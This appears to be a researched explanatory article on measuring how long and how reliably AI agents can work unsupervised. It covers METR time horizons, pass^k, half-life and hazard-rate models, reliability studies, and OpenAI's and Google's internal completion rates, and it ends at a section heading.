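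An agent can also run for days without doing anything that METR would call a long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

And T50 is the length at which the agent fails half the time, so somebody still has to check the result.

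At its T50 length, an agent may solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, whereas METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks an agent can do.

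### Whose hours are they?

The professionals whose times METR used were skilled but new to the projects they worked on. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would be faster.

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix some real issues in METR's own code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held elsewhere, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have an even chance on jobs that take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. The ratios come from a small set of issues and could be quite different in another project, but it makes sense that maintainers would be faster. In the calendar library, a maintainer already knows about the rule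 against outside packages and the existing helper function, while a contractor could lose a morning to each.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working and whether the grading is fully automatic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scored above 8. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This supports the trend, though not the absolute numbers.

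Automated grading also makes measured horizons longer, as METR found when it had maintainers judge the patches. Horizons seem to be shorter for work inside AI companies as well. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks.

### From two seconds to a working week

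In the 2025 study, T50 rose from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

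The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 model did so in only 2 of 32. This suggests that part of the improvement came from recovering better from mistakes. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with GPT-4's 8. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and the ones it failed were harder.

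By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original results had taken people eight hours or less. In January it had released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set, and the results generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

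The growth rate changed more. Horizons that double every seven months grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, put the new rate at a factor of about ten a year. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and could no longer increase that use so quickly.

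Even the enlarged set was soon too easy. It had 31 tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them, and none of the measured times was above 18.5 hours. The shortage of hard tasks had already made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 very uncertain. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

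METR's next update came out on November 20, with a new set of tasks called TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, including some tasks that depended on judgment, on which the models did much worse.

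Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish time-horizon tasks that take a person about a week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not shown up yet.

If a working week is 40 hours, two more doublings would bring agents close to the one-month horizon in the 2025 forecast. At the current rate, they would get there in seven or eight months, around the middle of 2027, which is a year before the early end of the forecast range. This calculation is rough because "about a week" is inexact and estimated task lengths are less reliable than measured ones. Measuring them would take a lot of human time, since four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and all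 the human attempts in the 2025 study together took 2,529.

### Is ten times longer always ten times as impressive?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked this assumption on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that could be steep in some places and flat in others, depending on the results.

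Difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task was therefore hardly more difficult for them than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten and look the same on METR's chart.

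The researchers tested their version by fitting it to some of the tasks and predicting results on the others. It did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The flat stretch therefore mostly affects the chart's estimates for older models, where the horizon could jump from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour without much gain in capability.

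Today's best models are far beyond 30 minutes, but the finding still matters for them because difficulty may not rise with human completion time in the same way for week-long tasks as for hour-long ones. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 16 hours, a modest improvement in models could raise their time horizons sharply, while a steeper rise in difficulty there could make real progress look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time for any longer set of tasks, which would show either pattern.

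They don't dispute that growth has been exponential. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and adjusted the scale, their chart was almost identical to METR's. So METR's method seems to measure software ability well on these tasks, even where its conversion into human time is misleading.

### Why the growth rate is more certain than the hours

The task lengths are uncertain. METR treats them as exact, although many come from only a few people, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's value instead of a usable measurement. When ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, accounted for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%.

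A consistent error would distort the results more. If METR's professionals as a group were faster or slower than the typical engineer by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The correct figure for a published horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92 hours.

Another problem is that METR's task lengths ignore failed human attempts. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If half the people who try a task fail, the average time of those who succeed makes the task look easier than it is. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failures lengthens the task estimates and raises the agents' horizons by 28–47%. But not every failure shows that a task was hard. Epoch AI notes that some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and that the pay scheme gave them a reason to quit early and move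 on to something more profitable. The right correction is probably between zero and ErnestScribbler's full adjustment.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on the chart without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point about their choice of tasks, since an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon.

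Such errors matter less for forecasts when growth is this fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by a little over four months. Even if the horizons were ten times too long, agents would reach any given length only about a year later than the chart suggests, provided the trend continued. But the difference between 17 hours and 92 matters a great deal to someone deciding what to give an agent today.

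Errors that affect some models more than others can change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than an ordinary engineer. The newest models are the ones that solve those tasks, so their horizons would be longer than the chart shows, and growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

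Choices in the analysis can also affect some models' results more than others'. In March, METR (2026) warned that as models solved more of the tasks, its results were becoming more sensitive to these choices. It had just corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique for keeping fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the T50s of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

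A reliable estimate of past growth also doesn't determine future growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The curves fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so anyone who extends the trend by several years is relying on an assumption that METR's data can't test.

### Horizons outside software

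Soon after the original study, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks, given that most emails take much less than an hour. Part of its answer was that a time horizon applies only to the kind of work used to measure it.

Horizons for different kinds of work can be far apart at any one time. Chess is an extreme example. A speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI cites, suggests that computers in the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or even days on chess, though those programs could do almost nothing else. In spring 2025, when the best horizon on METR's tasks was an hour or two, the best systems scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple jobs on an ordinary computer that take people a median of 112 seconds. That score is now long out of date.

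In follow-up work, METR found that time horizons grew at a similar exponential rate in several other fields, though their lengths were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, so it may not work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian found that this held well overall for METR's software tasks. But they cite METR's finding that how long a task took humans was a poor guide to AI success on questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a model might fail a one-minute task and pass a one-hour task, and an employer could learn very little about either from a single T50.

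The recent speed-up may also be narrower than it looks on the chart. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that AI progress had clearly accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

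## Can an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

Few people would leave an agent unsupervised on tasks at its T50, where it succeeds only half the time. Most would be happier with a 90% success rate, but even then, the chance that the agent succeeds every time falls quickly as the number of attempts grows.

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Researchers were already using pass@k to test code generation when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where people need the same good result every time.

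Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over eight attempts:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 = 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9^8 = 43%

The same agent is almost certain to succeed at least once and more likely than not to fail at least once.

Researchers estimate an agent's chance of succeeding at a task by running the task many times and counting the successes. In the calendar example, nine of 20 runs ended in a fix the maintainers would merge. Twenty runs make 190 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 36 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 36/190, or 19%. Both fail in 55 pairs, which leaves 135 with at least one success, so pass@2 is 135/190, or 71%. A benchmark averages these figures over all its tasks.

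A mathematician who wants a proof cares about pass@k, because one success is enough. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt, 500 independent attempts will produce a proof more than 99% of the time. Lean can check each attempt, so the failures use up only computing time. A customer-service agent gets one attempt per customer, and a refund to the wrong account is a failure even if the next seven are right. Bug fixes are somewhere in between. An engineer can run an agent eight times but then needs a way to identify a good patch, and passing the tests isn't enough to show that a patch is good.

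### The same job eight times, or eight different jobs

The 43% assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task, but real tasks vary. If one agent has a 90% chance of solving each of ten tasks, and another always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, both average 90% on a single attempt. Over eight attempts, the first agent's pass^8 is 43%, while the second agent's is still 90%. But the second agent's pass@8 is also only 90%, because more attempts at the tenth task won't help.

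Real agents fall between these two. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, a model's runs at the same task agree far more often than independent runs would. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published a small coding test in September that shows the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) on 21 tasks, and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. With three runs per task, it must have solved 18 or 19 of them every time, for a pass^3 of 86% or 90%. If each run had independently had a 92% chance of success, the expected pass^3 would have been 78%.

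This consistency is much more useful when the work repeats than when every job is new. An office that produces the same report every Monday can try an agent on it a few times and then predict with some confidence whether the agent will keep succeeding. But both imaginary agents have the same 43% chance of completing eight different jobs picked at random from work on which they average 90%.

### A customer who wants to return a water bottle

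τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a written policy to follow. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and tells her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

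GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, passed 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some requests correctly almost every time. Yao and colleagues also read 36 of its failures. In just over half, it gave the customer wrong information or entered the wrong details in a tool. In others, it broke a policy rule or dealt with only part of a request.

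These scores should be read with some caution. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A faulty task that no agent can pass lowers both pass@k and pass^k. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that invalid tasks remain after revisions and that the way τ-bench combines its scores overstates some models' performance.

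Models have since become much better at this kind of request. In a comparison of voice and text agents in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents with reasoning models score about 85%. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and created the benchmark, has therefore added harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 internal documents, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules and even learn which tools exist. When the benchmark launched in March, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt, and no model's pass^4 was above 13.4%. Even when the researchers supplied the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

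Scores on the bank tasks have roughly doubled since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. These average scores don't show how often a model would succeed four times out of four. The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can build the customer-service agent themselves from a business's records and a client's requirements. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a version written by experts.

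### Ninety-nine percent, a hundred times over

Success rates also multiply within a single job. If a job takes 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the whole, the agent finishes successfully 0.99^100 of the time, or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to a given level s:

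H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of getting one step right. For an even chance of success, s is 0.5.

| Success per step | Steps at which overall success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Optimists and skeptics both use this arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a benchmark of short tasks, yet it lets an agent do jobs ten times as long. Jason Gorman, a software trainer, argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026) that going from 90% to 99% means removing nine in every ten errors and is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again.

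Gorman's claim comes from experience with high-integrity software, and AI agents may not follow the same pattern. If each doubling of the time horizon halves an agent's mistakes per hour of human work, the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months would cut mistakes tenfold in about a year. But that is an extrapolation from T50, and nobody has measured whether errors on very easy work are falling as fast.

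The calculation also ignores the chance to fix mistakes, though programmers fix most of theirs before anyone else sees the code. Gorman includes the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and catches nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Gorman doubts that checks this good would be worth their price over long jobs, and expects that keeping a person involved will be the most economical option.

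### The half-life of an agent

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and T50 becomes the agent's half-life:

P = 0.5^(t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

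The other horizons follow directly. For an 80% chance, set P to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T80 / T50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

T80 is therefore about a third of T50, and the same calculation with 0.99 shows that T99 is about one seventieth of T50. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about nine minutes with 99% reliability.

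The half-life model has one adjustable number per agent, and in 2025 it matched METR's results about as well as METR's two-number curve. It also suggested that agents failed at long tasks because these consist of smaller tasks, and agents rarely recovered from failing one. But it somewhat overestimated agents' success on short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts a T80 of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Across AI models, however, METR found that T80 was four to six times shorter than T50, while the half-life model predicts that it is about three times shorter.

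A constant failure rate didn't fit people's results well either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed stronger and weaker engineers.

In February 2026, Ord stopped assuming that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had let the rate change by raising t / T50 to a power k. When k is 1, this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

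The choice of curve makes little difference near T50 but a huge one for very reliable work. These are the predictions for an agent with a T50 of ten hours:

| Curve | T80 | T99 | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, with b = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |
| Falling failure rate, with k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |

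The curve with a falling failure rate gave a 99% horizon (T99) one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve did when both were fitted to the same data. Both fit about equally well, so a T99 quoted to the minute mostly reflects the choice of formula, and Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Does the risk really fall as an agent works?

The falling curve may mean that agents find and fix their mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall T50 is 2.6 hours. A single half-life of 2.6 hours would predict 7% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 25%, almost all of them the easier kind. In the combined curve, the risk of failure appears to fall during a task, although it is constant within each one.

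Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success curves like these can't rule it out, however much data they are based on, and uses repeated runs to learn more. With a constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task four times is as likely as passing a four-hour task once. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of T50, even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.

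In an analysis that Zhao cites, that horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than T50, a smaller drop than a constant failure rate would predict. An agent with a T50 of ten hours would have an even chance of passing all four runs on a task of a little over four hours. Zhao's own tests found no sign that risk falls during a task. For the five best models in METR's older data, they suggested that risk rises, while results from the newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All these findings rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A rising risk could mean that mistakes pile up, or just that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest.

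Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether mistakes accumulate, using a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right. But without room to reason before answering, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went along.

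To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers added more errors. A model that predicts what comes next may treat a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. Larger models had the same weakness.

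In models that reason before answering, earlier errors did not make new ones more likely, and the models could handle far longer sums. When the researchers put many additions into a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could not complete four. These are 2025 models, and nearly all of today's agents reason before answering. So the objection that agents can recover is partly right, and language models do not inevitably make more errors after earlier ones.

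Keeping a running total is an unusual task, however, because the model gets no signal when it makes a mistake. In software work, it often does. If the calendar fix calls a function that an old version of Python lacks, CI fails and the agent can try again. But every test may pass if the agent adds the missing hour only where the library prints its list, and then the agent has no reason to revisit the fix.

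### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions with 12 measures in total.

| Dimension | Question | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost? | Five runs of every task |
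| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, failing tools, new data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model reviews its actions |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

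Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had survived the audit and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. Agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail when someone reworded a request. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave more accurate confidence ratings. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

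The consistency result is easy to misread because the score rates consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, the same as one that passes all five. If a better model then passes four of the five, its consistency drops to 0.36, although its pass^2 rises from 0 to 60%. The researchers chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from ability. But consistency can stay flat while agents get closer to succeeding every time, so an employer should look at pass^k as well.

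The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each, and weighting the measures differently could change the overall trend. Its finding about confidence is harder to dismiss and matters more for unsupervised work. An agent that fails one job in ten would be far easier to leave unsupervised if it could tell which job it had failed, because a person could check that one and skip the other nine. Recent models had become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

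## How often do agents finish the work AI companies give them?

Benchmarks test agents on tasks chosen for testing. AI companies also have records of the ordinary work their employees hand to agents, and in 2026 some began to publish figures from those records. Their employees get new models before anyone else and know how to use them, so if agents can work unsupervised anywhere, they should be able to at these companies. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development takes direct evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. So far, OpenAI has published the most detail.

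### A research intern that needs directing

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows any amount of help. An agent that finishes one three-day job in five, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify. OpenAI's other findings suggest that its agents needed a lot of direction. People stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

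The agents were still useful. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, the research organization's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Running time is a poor measure of work done, though, because the hours an agent spends on the wrong fix count just as much as hours spent on the right one.

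### From 23% to 46% in seven months

On November 18, OpenAI published a second account, which estimated how often agents finished a task with no intervention at all. EconoTimes reports these figures:

| Work given to agents | Period | Finished without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four human hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | March | 13% |
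| Tasks of four to eight human hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and monitoring one means watching it for signs of trouble. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users.

These percentages don't show how much of the work eventually got done. Suppose researchers give agents 100 six-hour tasks. The agents finish 35 alone and 40 after a person steps in, and they fail the remaining 25. The unassisted completion rate is 35%, and 53% of the successes (40 of 75) needed help, but three-quarters of the work got done.

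That may be why researchers value agents that so often need their help. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of what respondents would really give up. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

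### Who decides that a task succeeded?

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort work sessions by outcome. The agent judged success only on tasks where it could find out what had happened, and OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its charts. The task lengths were estimates of how long a human would take, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

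Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The true rate is probably toward the low end, because a researcher who gives up on an agent's work is likely to leave less evidence than one who uses it. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable, and this example may not apply to the later figures.

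The classifier can also make mistakes of its own. An experiment may run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

### Did the agents improve, or did people give them easier work?

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Success rates differ so much between kinds of work that such a change could have raised the average substantially even if agents had not improved. For example, if agents had a constant success rate of 25% on serving code and 79% on monitoring jobs, a shift from only serving code in March to 39% monitoring jobs and 61% serving code in October would have raised the average from 25% to 46%.

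This is an extreme case, but use shifted somewhat in that direction. In September, OpenAI listed monitoring runs among the uses that had grown notably since January, measured by the amount of text agents produced. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to do themselves.

On the other hand, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Two jobs that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty, and a researcher who trusts agents more will probably hand over the harder one. That would lower the success rate and hide part of the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving March's tasks to October's agents, or by publishing monthly rates for each kind of work. Until then, the doubling is good evidence that agents finish more of what researchers give them, but weaker evidence of how much the agents have improved.

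### Twelve minutes or 26.7 hours?

Google has also released internal data in the Gemini 4 Argon model card, a document describing how the company built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card as last updated on October 13. The writer Ramez Naam used both companies' data to calculate how long a task their agents could complete with 80% success, then compared the results with projections from benchmarks.

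| Projected 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| For the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| For the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| In the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

*AI 2027* is an influential forecast in which AI soon takes over AI research. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google.

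The 26.7 hours is a projection, not a measurement. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The projection converts a newer model's ECI score into hours using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizons.

OpenAI's published rates lead to a workplace figure close to Naam's. Suppose METR's curve applies, and the tasks in the two ranges typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range). The four success rates then give these horizons:

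| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, and the 80% horizons extend the curve far below two hours. But it suggests why, as Naam also found, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve, so the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% horizon alone doesn't show most of the improvement, although it is the more relevant measure for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone.

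### How much of the gap is real?

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that people at work sometimes ask for the impossible, because the data doesn't exist or the experiment can't work. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks. Even a few of them would shorten an 80% horizon considerably. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours on tasks that can be done, and mix in some that can't:

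| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 75 minutes | 8 hours |
| 15% | 38 minutes | 7 hours |
| 19% | 8 minutes | 6.2 hours |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could finish only 80%. Impossible tasks could explain a large part of Naam's ratios, but they can't easily explain OpenAI's results on longer work. Reports of METR's November update suggest that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours. If so, METR's curve predicts that it will finish about 93% of three-hour tasks. For impossible tasks alone to lower that to 46%, about half the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated would have to be impossible.

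ECI may also be the wrong index, which matters most for the projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Since 50% horizons are at least four times as long as 80% horizons, that projection implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, well beyond a 40-hour week. The projection for OpenAI's own models looks more reasonable. It is 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours. So a poor index probably doesn't explain the ratio of 33, though it may have inflated the ratio of 133.

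The addendum's remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence about the best agents. That could help explain why the ratio falls from 133 to 33 when both sides use the same model, but not why it is still 33. There is some evidence that Anthropic's models have trouble with ordinary work too. Kelly Hong tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, though these two lead its capabilities index.

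METR and OpenAI may also be counting different hours. METR counts the time a task takes skilled people who are new to the code. On METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's estimates are for "a human". If that means a researcher who already knows the code, converting METR's hours into OpenAI's would shrink the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The conversion is based on a handful of issues in one organization's code, but this objection could remove more of the gap than any other.

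Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can give an agent at work. A manager at OpenAI who wants to know how much work agents will finish should use the company's own rates, which include impossible requests. The ratio of 33 is much less reliable as a measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate the agents' ability.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

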